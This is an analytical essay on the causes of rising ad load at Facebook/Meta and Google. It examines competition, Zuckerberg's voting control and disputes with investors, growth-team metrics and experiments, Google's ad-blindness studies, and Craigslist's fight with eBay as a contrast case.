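Competition for attention is a poor explanation of the rise in Facebook's ad load. If the load tripled between 2014 and 2022 to about 20%, it started at around 7%, and part of the increase probably came before TikTok was a significant competitor. While TikTok was a strong rival, the main feed's ad load stayed almost level, moving from 20.0% in the second quarter of 2022 (a figure that also includes Canada) to 19.7% in January 2025. TikTok may have stopped the increase, or Meta may have already reached the most profitable level. Neither would be evidence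 that competition was forcing Meta to show more ads.

Competition might still have raised ad load indirectly, by making Meta spend billions on Reels and try to recover the money by showing more ads on its older features. But that would require Meta to have been holding back ads on those features, and the trial evidence does not connect any particular increase in ad load to the cost of Reels.

Ad prices are harder to interpret. In 2025 Meta sold more ads at higher prices, whereas a large increase in ad space on rival platforms would push prices down. Better targeting is a likely cause, and Meta expected most of its future revenue growth to come from more relevant ads. Competition for advertisers may have encouraged Meta to improve its targeting, but the prospect of higher profits would have done so even without rivals.

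Google's text ads are the clearest evidence that a lack of competition can lead platforms to intensify advertising. Google had about 90% of the search market, so it presumably faced less pressure than Facebook to compete for users' time. Yet its search ads team kept meeting its ambitious growth goal, increasingly by earning more from each search. Competition still had some effect, as in 2019, when Fisher suspected that Microsoft's browser was taking searches from Google. But competition cannot explain why Google could charge advertisers more without checking its rivals' prices.

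## What did Zuckerberg do when investors disagreed with him?

The founder's wishes are easier to distinguish from investors' pressure at Facebook than at Google, because Zuckerberg has run Facebook since he started it, while Page and Brin left most decisions to others.

In early 2012 Zuckerberg owned 28% of Facebook, according to eWeek. He controlled about 57% of the votes, partly because other early investors had given him the right to vote their shares. Gerut (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* that by October 2026 he owned about 13.4% of the company but held 60.6% of the votes, up from 53.7% in 2013.

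Zuckerberg's voting power rose partly because Meta bought back shares. Suppose a founder has 55 of a company's 100 votes. If employees receive new shares with 5 votes, the founder's portion falls to 55 of 105, or 52%. If the company then buys back shares with 10 votes from other people, the founder's portion rises to 55 of 95, or 58%. Meta paid for its buybacks mostly with profits from advertising, so ads have helped strengthen Zuckerberg's control as well as fund his projects.

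Other shareholders can protest, but they can't outvote Zuckerberg. In PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, supporters of a proposal to give every Meta share one vote say that 84% of outside shareholders backed it in 2024. Even if all of them had, Zuckerberg could have defeated it alone.

In a letter to investors before Facebook's listing, Zuckerberg (2012) wrote that "we make money to build better services", not the other way around (*Facebook IPO*). This is close to the founder-choice explanation. Fortune (2012) called the claim disingenuous, because Facebook's biggest success was helping advertisers target people using their data. But the claim could be true despite that success, since a founder who wants money for new services has as much reason to sell ads as one who wants to be rich. Zuckerberg was also writing to people he hoped would buy shares, so his later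 conflicts with investors are better evidence of what he wanted.

### The refusal to sell in 2006

In July 2006 Yahoo offered $1 billion for Facebook, which was two years old and unprofitable. Peter Thiel, an early investor and board member, later recalled that he and Jim Breyer, the other investor on the board, thought they should probably take the money. Zuckerberg, who was 22, opened the board meeting by saying it was a formality and they were obviously not going to sell. Thiel remembered him explaining that he would only use the money to start another social network, and he liked the one he had.

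Facebook had no public share price at the time, but investors soon had reason to be glad it had stayed independent. In October 2007 Microsoft bought a small stake at a $15 billion valuation. Microsoft was already selling banner ads on the site, and Facebook introduced its own advertising system that November. As an independent company, Facebook had to find its own revenue, but the site would very likely have carried ads under Yahoo too, because Yahoo depended on advertising.

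### Ad load from 2013 to 2016

When Facebook went public in May 2012, it had almost no advertising on phones, a weakness Cyran and Cox (2012) had warned investors about. Its share price fell from $38 at the offering to below $18 by September. Facebook began putting ads in its mobile feed that year, and by the end of 2013 most of its advertising revenue came from phones.

In July 2013 Zuckerberg told analysts that ads made up about 5% of the items in the feed. Investors wanted more ads, but in October the chief financial officer, David Ebersman, said that Facebook did not expect to raise this proportion significantly. The shares had jumped after that day's results, but they lost the whole gain within hours. The ad load was not the only bad news, because Ebersman had also admitted that younger teenagers were visiting less often.

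The limit did not last. By July 2016 a new chief financial officer, David Wehner, counted ad load among the main sources of growth and warned that it would matter much less after mid-2017. He repeated the warning in November and added that Facebook would spend heavily in 2017. The shares fell almost 6% the next day.

Investors correctly expected Facebook to stop adding ads so quickly, but its revenue growth didn't depend on adding them. In the last quarter of 2017 Facebook showed only 4% more ads than a year earlier but charged 43% more for each, so its advertising revenue rose by almost half (1.04 × 1.43 ≈ 1.49). More advertisers were bidding for space that had almost stopped growing. Holding back ads therefore cost Facebook little in the short run, and it later resumed adding them more quickly.

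### The share plan that Zuckerberg dropped in 2017

In December 2015 Zuckerberg promised to give away 99% of his Facebook shares during his lifetime. Selling them would have reduced his voting power, so in April 2016 Facebook proposed giving every shareholder two non-voting shares for each share they owned. He could then have sold two thirds of his stake and kept all his votes.

Investors sued in Delaware, where Facebook was incorporated. They argued that Zuckerberg was getting lasting control without paying the other shareholders for it. Their evidence included text messages in which Marc Andreessen, who was on the board committee that was supposed to bargain with Zuckerberg, gave him advice during the talks. Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, a few days before Zuckerberg was due to testify.

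The shares hardly moved. Zuckerberg said he no longer needed the plan because the share price had risen enough for him to fund his philanthropy and keep control for at least 20 years. The price had gone from about $110 to about $170, so he could raise the same amount by selling 35% fewer shares. Advertising had produced most of that increase, which gave him a personal reason to want advertising to keep growing. But the lawsuit probably mattered too, since he gave up the plan just before he would have had to defend it in court. A controlling shareholder still has legal duties to the others, so investors can press him without relying on their votes.

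### Less time on Facebook and the crash of July 2018

On January 11, 2018, Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from businesses and publishers. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook but make that time more valuable. The shares fell 4.5% the next day. Three weeks later he reported that an earlier change, showing fewer viral videos, had cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day.

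This is some of the best evidence that he would accept less of something advertisers pay for. But it cost Facebook little. Advertising revenue in the first quarter of 2018 was 50% higher than a year before, and by early February the share price was higher than before the announcement. Zuckerberg also may not have meant it as a sacrifice. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported from internal documents that Facebook's staff had worried that people were commenting and posting less, and that the new feed was partly meant to reverse this. A feed where people spend 5% less time but keep posting could earn more in the long run.

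The larger clash came on July 25, when Wehner warned that revenue growth would slow in both remaining quarters and that operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, would drop from 44% to the mid-30s over several years. Facebook was spending more on security and on removing harmful posts. It was also promoting Stories, which earned less than the main feed, and giving people more choices about how it used their data. The shares fell 19% the next day, cutting Facebook's value by about $119 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any American company.

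Facebook had about $42 billion in cash and securities and no debt, so Zuckerberg did not need investors' money, and he kept to his plans. The operating margin fell from 50% in 2017 to 45% in 2018 and 34% in 2019, though a $5 billion privacy fine accounted for seven points of the 2019 drop. Growth in advertising revenue slowed from 42% in the second quarter of 2018 to 30% in the fourth, and the shares took about a year and a half to recover. His persistence suggests that a low share price could not quickly change his plans.

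### Virtual reality and the Altimeter letter

Zuckerberg's most expensive disagreement with investors before AI was over virtual reality. In March 2014, Facebook agreed to buy the headset maker Oculus for about $2 billion, and Facebook's shares fell 7% the next day. In 2021 he renamed the company Meta to emphasize the metaverse, a set of virtual worlds where he expected people to work and socialize. Reality Labs, the division that builds Meta's headsets and smart glasses, has lost large sums since Meta began publishing the division's results.

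| Year | Operating profit from Meta's apps ($ billion) | Reality Labs' operating loss ($ billion) | Loss as a share of the apps' profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 57.0 | 10.2 | 18% |
| 2022 | 42.7 | 13.7 | 32% |
| 2023 | 62.9 | 16.1 | 26% |
| 2024 | 87.1 | 17.7 | 20% |

Nearly all of the apps' revenue comes from advertising. When that revenue stopped growing in 2022, virtual reality looked much more expensive. In February, Meta's shares fell 26% in a day after the company reported fewer daily users on Facebook and warned that Apple's new privacy rules would cost it about $10 billion in revenue. By October 24, the shares were down more than 60% for the year, according to Botros (2022).

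That day Brad Gerstner, head of the investment firm Altimeter, published an open letter to Zuckerberg. Altimeter owned only 0.1% of Meta, according to Tech Newsday's *Altimeter wants Meta to cut spending and jobs* (2022). Gerstner objected to how Zuckerberg spent Meta's profit but had no complaint about advertising. In a passage that Equity Mates quotes, he praised the core business, which had made more than $45 billion in operating profit the year before. He wrote that if the company invested only $1 billion or $2 billion a year in the metaverse, investors could concentrate on the core business and on AI, according to Payment Expert's *Time to get fit* (2022).

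Two days later Meta reported that revenue had fallen 4% and forecast 2023 costs of $96–101 billion. The shares lost another quarter of their value. On November 9 Zuckerberg cut 11,000 jobs, about 13% of the staff, and in March 2023 he announced 10,000 more cuts. The table compares what Gerstner wanted with what Meta did.

| Measure | Altimeter's proposal | Meta in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Cut by at least 20% | Down 22% over the year |
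| Investment in equipment and buildings | $25 billion a year | $28.1 billion |
| Metaverse investment | No more than $5 billion a year | Reality Labs lost $16.1 billion |
| Free cash flow | $40 billion a year | $43.0 billion |

Investors got most of what they wanted, and the share price almost tripled in 2023. But Zuckerberg kept the project they most disliked, and its losses grew.

The letter may have changed little, because Zuckerberg had told staff a month earlier that Meta would freeze hiring and restructure, according to Silicon UK's *Meta Shareholder Urges Job Cuts, Metaverse Spending Reduction*. With revenue falling, the owner of a private company would have cut costs too. The best evidence that the share price mattered is that Meta kept lowering its cost forecast after the October crash, and its 2023 costs came to $88 billion, well below the range it had forecast in October. Managers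 must have planned some of the job cuts before the crash, but the October forecast did not include savings on that scale.

Meta's advertising revenue grew again in 2023, rising 16%, as the company showed 28% more ads at prices 9% lower. Much of the new ad space was in Reels, Meta's competitor to TikTok, so it is hard to attribute the increase to pressure from angry shareholders. Meta had also increased the number of ads by 18% in 2022, before the job cuts, although the timing of the 2023 increase does fit the investor-pressure explanation.

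### Borrowing investors' money for AI

After about a year of restraint, Zuckerberg raised Meta's investment in equipment and buildings from $28 billion in 2023 to $39 billion in 2024 and $72 billion in 2025, mainly for AI. In April 2024 he warned investors that the new AI products would take years to become profitable, and that Meta's share price was often volatile when it invested in a product before earning much from it. The shares fell by more than 10% the next day, but he kept spending. By October 2026 Meta was forecasting investment of $135–140 billion for the year, according to Gerut.

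Until recently, advertising paid for all this, but now it covers only part of the cost. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's revenue rose 26% but its costs rose 68%, partly because of legal settlements. Management forecasts from May showed that the company would need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. Zuckerberg told a committee of Meta's board that he would not support a large share sale that reduced his voting power, according to *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026).

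His majority was not in immediate danger. If a founder holds a fraction v of the votes and the company issues new one-vote shares equal to a fraction n of the existing votes, the founder's portion becomes v / (1 + n). It reaches one half when

n = 2v − 1

Zuckerberg had 60.6% of the votes, so Meta could have issued about 1.2 billion new shares, increasing the total votes by 21.2%, before he lost his majority. Gerut reported from the company's filing that this could have raised about $700 billion. But Zuckerberg also faced a proposed California tax on billionaires. *Meta loses $124bn in value* (Ingham, 2026) reports that he told the board that selling shares to pay it would reduce his votes to 53%. Meta could then increase the total votes by only 6%, which would raise about $200 billion at the same share price and might be less than it needs.

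After eight months of talks, Zuckerberg and the committee agreed on a new version of the plan he had dropped in 2017. Each shareholder would receive one non-voting Class C share for every share they owned, and Meta could sell more Class C shares to raise money. *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg at one point asked for 20 new shares for each existing one, which the committee called excessive. Without limits on selling, he could have sold all his new shares and kept 60.6% of the votes while owning about 0.6% of the company. Under the final agreement, he can sell a fifth of his new shares freely but must give up a voting share for each of the others he sells.

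Companies that Zuckerberg controls approved the plan in writing on October 20, 2026. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) explains that they held 56.1% of the votes, so Meta did not need a shareholder meeting. It published the plan with its results the next day. The shares rose by as much as 7% at first, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). On October 22, they fell 7%, cutting the company's value by $124 billion, as investors took in how much money it would need. Some of the fall may have had other causes, since technology shares fell generally and a judge had just ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over its handling of users' data.

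Shareholders sued on October 27, claiming that Zuckerberg had bullied the committee and that its members were not independent of him. One member, Tony Xu, had disclosed that he was a personal friend of Zuckerberg. Meta has since agreed not to issue any Class C shares while the lawsuits continue, and a trial is due in April 2027 (Dobler, 2026, *Meta setzt die Ausgabe der C-Aktien während der Klagen aus*). Shareholders have now used lawsuits to stop or delay two of Zuckerberg's share plans, though they could not have won a vote on either.

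The agreement also gives Zuckerberg a new reason to care about the share price. He can receive further Class C shares only if the price reaches what Meta calls "extraordinary" targets. The shares would give him more stock to sell without losing votes. Higher advertising profits are one of the surest ways to reach the targets. At the 2026 annual meeting he named better apps and advertising among four big opportunities in AI, according to Barchart. In the third quarter Meta showed more ads than a year earlier and charged more for each, but it had been doing both before it needed outside money.

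### Did ads pay for his independence?

These disputes suggest an argument for founder choice. Advertising profits are the best way for Zuckerberg to fund a project that investors dislike, because he doesn't have to give up votes or repay the money. We would therefore expect him to resist investors much more readily over spending than over advertising, and he largely did. He kept spending on security in 2018, virtual reality in 2022 and AI in 2024 while the company's shares fell.

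A low share price seems to have changed Zuckerberg's plans only when the advertising business was also in trouble. When the shares fell in 2018 and 2024 while revenue was still growing, he kept spending. The large cuts of 2022 and 2023 are the main evidence that the share price eventually constrained him, but revenue was falling then too, and he still did not give up virtual reality.

Zuckerberg sometimes held ads back, but in most cases he only delayed them. Meta started Reels and Stories with few ads, and WhatsApp went without them for eleven years after Facebook agreed to buy it. When Meta launched Threads, a rival to Twitter, in July 2023, Zuckerberg said it would think about making money only once the app was on a clear path to a billion users. Meta began testing ads there in January 2025, when Threads had just over 300 million. A patient profit-seeker would also wait until people had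 formed a habit. The 2018 feed change and that year's privacy choices are better examples of restraint, because Facebook gave up some user time and data on a service that already had plenty of ads. Zuckerberg could easily afford this, because revenue was growing by more than 30% a year.

The weak point in the founder-choice argument is that these disputes were mostly about what to do with the profits. If Facebook had belonged to ordinary shareholders, they might have wanted just as many ads and taken the money as dividends instead of spending it on headsets. Showing that Zuckerberg's ambitions increased advertising would require a case where Meta added ads because one of his projects cost more. Hegeman's testimony that Meta raised its ad load to meet revenue targets comes closest, but managers could have set those targets to pay for Zuckerberg's plans, to satisfy investors, or to beat the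 previous year's results.

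## Did growth teams and their metrics drive the increase?

A company that tries to beat last year's results every year may keep adding advertising even if neither its founder nor its investors ask for more. A growth team makes this easier because it turns improvement into routine work. The team chooses a measure, such as the number of people who use the service each month. It then shows a change to a random group of users and compares them with users who still have the old version. If the measure is higher among those who got the change, the company releases it to everyone, and the staff behind it can expect credit at their next review.

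Tiny changes can add up to a large increase. Fifty changes that each raise a measure by 0.5% raise it by about 28% together (1.005^50 ≈ 1.28). Google's search ads team, which aimed for revenue growth of roughly 20% a year, could have reached its goal with 37 changes of that size. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which collected the views of experts from 15 platforms and four universities, reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and that Meta runs hundreds of thousands. Zuckerberg could not review them all, so most decisions about which changes to launch have to follow a rule.

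In practice, the total gain is smaller than multiplying the test results would give. Some changes do well in a short test by luck, and others lose their effect as the novelty wears off. A badge that Pinterest tested raised daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later. If fifty gains of 0.5% shrink to 0.2% each, the total falls from 28% to about 10.5%.

Whether a change counts as an improvement depends on the metric. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) describes an experiment on more than 5 million people searching for apps to install. Showing six ads instead of one raised revenue per user by 43% but reduced installs by up to 5%, so a team responsible for installs would reject a change that a team responsible for revenue would release.

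### What Facebook's growth team measured

Chamath Palihapitiya joined Facebook in 2007 and built its growth team. His investment firm, Social Capital, says the team took Facebook from 50 million users to more than 700 million. In Y Combinator's *Growth Office Hours with Anu Hariharan and Gustaf Alstromer*, Hariharan credits Facebook with pioneering this kind of team. According to *The Rot at Facebook*, Palihapitiya wanted the group to become "the Growth Circle", which Steven Levy's history of Facebook calls "a power center in the company".

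The team first tried to increase sign-ups. It then counted new, departing and returning users and found that departures and returns far outnumbered new registrations, according to Growth.Talent, a website about growth specialists. If a service gained 5 million new users a month, lost 10 million and won back 8 million, reducing departures by a fifth would add 2 million users a month. Adding as many through sign-ups would require 40% more of them.

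Facebook therefore tried to get each new user to seven friends within ten days. In 2008 it introduced People You May Know, which suggests friends to add. *Meet Facebook’s Secret Weapon to Reaching the Next Billion Members* (Zarya, 2017) describes how the team also studied where people gave up during registration, had the site translated into 100 languages and created Facebook Lite for slow connections and basic phones.

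Nobody knows how many users Facebook would have had without this work. Alex Schultz, an early member of the team, acknowledged in a talk on the audio site Ximalaya that no A/B test had compared Facebook with and without a growth team. He thought the product might have spread anyway because so many people wanted it.

Recruiting users does not by itself intensify advertising, and it can lower revenue per user. If a platform earns $10 from each of its 100 million users and then adds 100 million users in poorer countries who bring in $2 each, its revenue rises from $1 billion to $1.2 billion, but its revenue per user falls from $10 to $6.

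The growth team probably raised revenue per user in less direct ways. People have more reason to open Facebook when their friends are there, so they spend more time on it and see more ads. A larger audience also attracts more advertisers, who bid against one another and push up ad prices. The extra revenue can pay for further growth. But Facebook needed other staff to build the auctions and targeting that turned this audience into money.

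### Bosworth's memo

On June 18, 2016, Andrew Bosworth, who ran Facebook's advertising products, wrote a memo to colleagues called "The Ugly." He argued that connecting people was good in itself, even if it led to a death through bullying or a terrorist attack. He wrote that this justified all of Facebook's growth work, including "questionable contact importing practices" and wording that kept people searchable by friends. The Next Web's *Top Facebook exec defended data collection in leaked 2016 memo* (2018) printed the full text after BuzzFeed News obtained it.

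Bosworth wrote that Facebook wasn't doing this for itself, "Or for our stock price (ha!)". He never mentioned advertising, although advertising was his job and ad load was one of the main sources of Facebook's revenue growth that year. He claimed that Facebook would be less than half its size without aggressive growth tactics. If he was right, the growth team had more than doubled the number of users.

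After the leak, Bosworth said he had not agreed with the memo even when he wrote it and had wanted to start a debate. Zuckerberg said he and most people at Facebook had strongly disagreed with it. The memo is therefore poor evidence that Facebook's managers would have accepted deaths for the sake of growth, but it is better evidence of how the growth team worked. Bosworth's readers would have known whether Facebook used the tactics he listed. His claim about Facebook's size is a guess, for the reason Schultz gave.

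### Goals for time spent

Time spent links growth work to intensification more directly. Lawsuits over harm to young people have made some of Facebook's goals public. In February 2026 a lawyer showed jurors in Los Angeles emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg set goals of double-digit increases in time spent, according to *Zuckerberg Testifies in Youth Screen Addiction Trial*. A 2016 email included a goal of a 12% increase over three years, Good Morning America reported.

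In a deposition that a New Mexico jury watched in March 2026, Zuckerberg acknowledged that time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals", but said the company had focused on other measures since sometime in 2017 (Lee (2026), in *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*).

Later documents make this change look less complete. According to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026), they contained "milestones" for daily Instagram use that rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026. That 15% increase over three years is larger than the 12% in the 2016 email. Zuckerberg called time a "proxy" for whether people found Instagram valuable and said this was different from asking a team to increase it. The distinction is reasonable if the milestones were only forecasts, but if employees' reviews or bonuses depended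 on reaching them, they were goals.

Kelly Stonelake, who worked at Meta for nearly 15 years, told Bansal (2026) that the company often framed its growth goals as maximizing engagement, time spent and how often people opened the apps each day (*Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles*). Stonelake is suing Meta over other matters, so she is not a neutral witness, but the documents from before 2017 support her account.

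Some of the goals concerned people who brought in little revenue. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles jury saw documents about increasing the time that 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, whose minimum age is 13. Zuckerberg testified that teenagers supply less than 1% of Meta's advertising revenue. If so, Meta had little to gain immediately from their extra hours, and more to gain from keeping them as users into adulthood.

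Longer use explains only part of the rise in revenue per user. Even if time per Meta user had grown by 12% every three years from 2013 to 2025, the total increase would have been 57%. Meta's quarterly advertising revenue per user grew at least 3.7-fold over that period. More ads per hour and higher ad prices must therefore have together more than doubled advertising revenue per hour of use.

The best evidence suggests that Meta's leaders, rather than routine testing, drove its decision to show more ads. According to testimony at the 2025 monopoly trial, Meta's chief revenue officer and other senior leaders had used their authority to raise ad load to meet Wall Street's performance projections, MLex reported. They may have used experiments to work out how many ads they could add.

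### How Google measured ad blindness

Careful experiments can also lead a company to show fewer ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google's search ads group studied ad blindness, people's learned habit of ignoring ads, and its opposite, which the group called sightedness, when good ads make people more willing to click.

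An ordinary test misses most of this learning. If Google shows a test group more ads, clicks rise at once because there are more ads to click on. Blindness develops over months, and its effect is often much smaller than the immediate one, so a seasonal change in how people respond to the extra ads can hide it. The researchers therefore added a post-period, in which both groups saw the same ads after months of seeing different ones. If the test group then clicked less than the other group, it must have learned to do so during the test.

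This method gave no results until the test was over, so the researchers ran a second experiment alongside the first. In the first, the same browsers saw the extra ads every day. In the second, Google showed the extra ads to a new random set of browsers each day, drawn from a large pool that otherwise saw the usual number. Only the first set had long experience of the extra ads, so the difference between the two sets' click rates on a given day showed how much people had learned so far.

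Google followed ten changes to its ads in this way. Each time, people's willingness to click moved towards a new stable level, quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly along an exponential curve. Suppose extra ads raise revenue by a fraction s at first, and learning eventually reduces clicks per ad by a fraction L. Revenue after t days, compared with a group that never saw the extra ads, is then

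relative revenue = (1 + s) × [1 − L(1 − e^(−t/τ))]

where a larger τ means slower learning. If s is 10%, L is 12% and τ is 60 days (all invented), revenue is 7% higher on day 14. The gain disappears by about day 85, and in the long run revenue is 3% lower. A team that stopped the test after two weeks would release the extra ads and record a success.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), the paper behind this work, found that people's willingness to click depended on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked before. Quality included an ad's relevance and how good its landing page was. Google could measure both in a short test and use them to predict the long-term effect. In 2011 it changed its ad auction to account for how each ad would affect people's later behavior. It also cut the ad load on phones by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was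 good for users and the business.

These results are a serious objection to the idea that testing always leads to more ads. They come from employees of the group that sold the ads, but if the findings were wrong, halving the ad load would have cost Google a lot of money just to improve its image. The method was limited, however, because each study usually took about three months, so Google had few of them, and its models were much worse at predicting the effects of changes to the page's design.

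Google was also still trying to maximize its own revenue, but over a longer period. The new measure gave it a reason to remove ads that would eventually lose it money, but not ads that people disliked and still clicked on. By 2019, some mobile searches again produced two and a half screens of ads, which Fox complained about in the code yellow emails.

### How often short tests mislead

Most short tests correctly show whether a change helps or hurts. Sigerson and colleagues found that in 200 experiments at Netflix, a decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Their experts agreed that complete reversals were rare. But the exceptions include changes to content quality and attempts to get too much money out of users, both of which matter for ad platforms. The effects of ad load can also keep changing for more than two months, as they did at Pandora.

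The table shows three reversals that the experts cited.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent falls | Time spent is higher after a year |
| Facebook turns off some quality controls, such as those against clickbait | People see about 0.4% more items after a month | People are less active after two years |
| YouTube ranks "trashy" videos lower | Watch time is down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time is higher after three months |

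In each case, a team that wanted more activity would have made the wrong choice if it had decided after a few weeks. Reversals may also be more common than the experts think, because few platforms have run enough long experiments to find them, though the companies in the table did. Relying on short tests can explain why a platform shows too many ads for a while, but a profit-seeking company has good reason to look for and correct such mistakes.

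### Is the culture a separate cause?

Zuckerberg did a lot to shape Facebook's growth culture. In ThinkApps' *How to Start a Startup*, Schultz recalls that Zuckerberg chose to count monthly active users when other companies were counting registered users. Growth.Talent's *Alex Schultz on Why Your North Star Isn't a Metric* (2026) reports that he also credits Zuckerberg with the aim of connecting the world, which came before any measure of it. On this account, the growth team carried out Zuckerberg's choice, so its work is not a rival explanation to his influence.

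Arturo Béjar, who worked on safety at Facebook and later advised Instagram, gave similar testimony in August 2026 in a group of states' case against Meta. He said the culture Zuckerberg had created made it "practically impossible" to introduce features to address safety problems, and that only Zuckerberg could have changed this (Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026)). Meta denied the states' allegations. It settled that month for $17 billion and agreed to limit teenagers' "likes" and time on its platforms (Lecher's *Meta to pay $17 billion — and limit 'likes' for teens* (2026)).

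Béjar's testimony fits either explanation. Zuckerberg may have wanted these results, or he may have started routines that kept producing them without his attention. He could overrule the routines, as he did with the 2018 feed change.

After the time-spent goals ended in 2017, teams that were only following Zuckerberg should soon have stopped favoring changes that increased time spent, while teams also driven by the growth culture would have kept releasing such changes and rewarding the people who made them. Meta's test results and performance reviews from 2016 to 2019 could show which happened. The Instagram milestones suggest that teams kept pursuing time spent, but by 2023 competition from TikTok gave Meta another reason to want it.

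It would also help to know which profitable changes managers rejected. Sigerson and colleagues report that test results are only one of several things platforms consider before releasing a change. If founders personally blocked many changes that would have raised revenue, they probably at least tacitly approved the rest. The teams' testing routine mattered more if hardly anyone above them looked at the results.

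Google's cut in mobile ads is the closest thing to a test of whether the measure itself affects the number of ads. Page and Brin controlled the company before and after the cut, yet a better measure led Google to halve the number of mobile ads. Smartphones were changing quickly in those years, so the measure may not be the only cause. But the founders' wishes alone can't easily explain why the cut followed these experiments.

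Google's goal of 20% annual growth in search advertising may be a better example of a routine that outlasted the people who started it, since it stayed in place under three chief executives. But Page was one of those executives, and he may have kept the goal because he approved of it. Budget papers showing whether anyone proposed a lower goal, and who rejected it, would be better evidence than how long the goal lasted.

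## What do companies with other owners and aims show?

Google and Facebook had powerful founders, demanding investors, rivals and revenue targets at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the increase in advertising. Comparing them with companies that lacked one or more of these can help, but no two companies differ in only one respect, so each comparison has to allow for the other differences.

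### Craigslist's reluctant majority

Craigslist is a website of classified ads for things like jobs, apartments and used furniture. Craig Newmark started it in 1995 as an email list of events in San Francisco. Most of the ads are free to post, and people visit the site to read them. Around the end of 1997, Microsoft's Sidewalk city guides asked Newmark to run banner ads, and he decided against it (Redgate, *Craig Newmark*). In early 1999 he decided to make as little money from the site as possible. He estimates that he turned down about $11 billion from bankers and venture capitalists (Lake, 2026, *Craigslist founder says his inspiration for donating $450 million started in Sunday*).

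Craigslist did charge for some listings, and at least one fee was meant to reduce the number of ads. Apartment brokers in New York reposted the same free ads so often that those pages became unusable. Some brokers told Newmark that a small charge would solve the problem, and Craigslist settled on $10, he recalled in Conversations with Tyler's *Craig Newmark on Institutional Maintenance, Giving Away Control, and the Internet* (2026).

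Phillip Knowlton, one of Craigslist's three shareholders, wanted much more revenue, and in 2002 he began demanding that the site charge for more of its services. When the others resisted, he threatened to sell his shares to a competitor. In August 2004 eBay paid $32 million for his stake. Knowlton received half, and Newmark and the chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, received $8 million each. eBay now owned 28.4% of Craigslist, Newmark 42.6% and Buckmaster 29%. eBay saw "tremendous untapped monetization potential" in the site and hoped to buy the rest, but Newmark and Buckmaster ignored most of its suggestions.

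They could do so without extra votes because together they owned 71.6% of the shares. They therefore also lost most of any profit the site gave up, whereas Zuckerberg would lose only about 13% of any profit Meta gave up. This makes their refusal to sell ads better evidence of what they wanted.

### eBay v. Newmark

In June 2007 eBay launched a competing classifieds site, Kijiji, in the United States. Its agreement with Craigslist allowed this, but eBay lost some of its rights as a shareholder. It refused to sell its stake, and on January 1, 2008 Newmark and Buckmaster used their control of the board to take three measures against it:

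1. They adopted a rights plan, or "poison pill", which would let other shareholders buy new shares for almost nothing if eBay bought more stock or an outsider acquired more than 15%. eBay could no longer sell its whole stake to one buyer.
2. They staggered the board, so that shareholders would elect one of the three directors at a time.
3. They offered one new share for every five to any shareholder who gave Craigslist the first chance to buy those shares in a future sale. They accepted the offer themselves. eBay declined, and its stake fell to 24.9%.

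Each of the last two measures was enough to take away eBay's seat on the board. Under Craigslist's voting system, each share carried three votes when there were three seats to fill, and a shareholder could give all three to one candidate. If there were 1,000 shares, eBay's 284 would give its candidate 852 votes. The other 716 shares would have 2,148 votes, or 716 for each of three candidates, so eBay was sure of one seat. The new shares reduced eBay's stake to 249 in every 1,000, which would give its candidate 747 votes, while the other shareholders could give three candidates 751 each and win every seat. Staggering the board had the same effect even without the new shares, because each election then filled only one seat, and the other shareholders could outvote eBay by 716 to 284.

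eBay sued in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specializes in company law. The judge, Chandler (2010), in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, canceled the poison pill and the share offer but let the staggered board stand, since Newmark and Buckmaster would control the board with or without it. The share offer was unfair because eBay would have had to give up its freedom to sell its shares, while the other two men's shares were already restricted.

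To keep the poison pill, Newmark and Buckmaster had to show that it was a reasonable response to a real threat. They argued that after they died, their heirs might sell to eBay, which would abandon Craigslist's culture of public service. Chandler found that they had adopted the pill to punish eBay for competing. He also held that directors of a for-profit company cannot use a poison pill to defend a strategy that openly rejects maximizing shareholders' wealth.

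But he did not order Craigslist to sell more ads. eBay had challenged the three measures, not the free listings, and Delaware courts usually accept a business decision if directors could rationally expect it to benefit shareholders eventually. Free listings pass that test easily because they attract the people brokers and employers pay to reach. Chandler noted that Newmark and Buckmaster could preserve Craigslist's culture while they held a majority, but he stopped them from using the company's powers against eBay to protect that culture after their deaths. His reasoning also suggests that directors are safer defending a free service as good for business than saying they do not want the money.

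eBay sold its stake back to Craigslist in 2015, according to Rao (2015), in *eBay sells a coveted prize back to Craigslist, ending long legal tussle*. By then it had failed for more than a decade to change how the site made money. It lacked the votes, and Craigslist had no public share price and did not need its cash.

Craigslist is therefore hard to reconcile with the profit-seeking baseline, which predicts that a company will take a clearly profitable opportunity whoever owns it. The site does charge for some listings. In 2010 it charged only for jobs in some cities and apartments in New York. AIM Group's *Craigslist revenue rebounds; traffic slide continues* (2022) listed fees for jobs, gigs, cars, services and items for sale, and estimated 2021 revenue at $660 million, with about 50 employees. Revenue later fell to $302 million, 70% below the 2018 level, according to Recruiting Headlines'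 *Craigslist revenue, traffic drops again*. Restraint did not protect Craigslist from rivals, although its plain, rarely changed site may have contributed more to the decline than its prices did.

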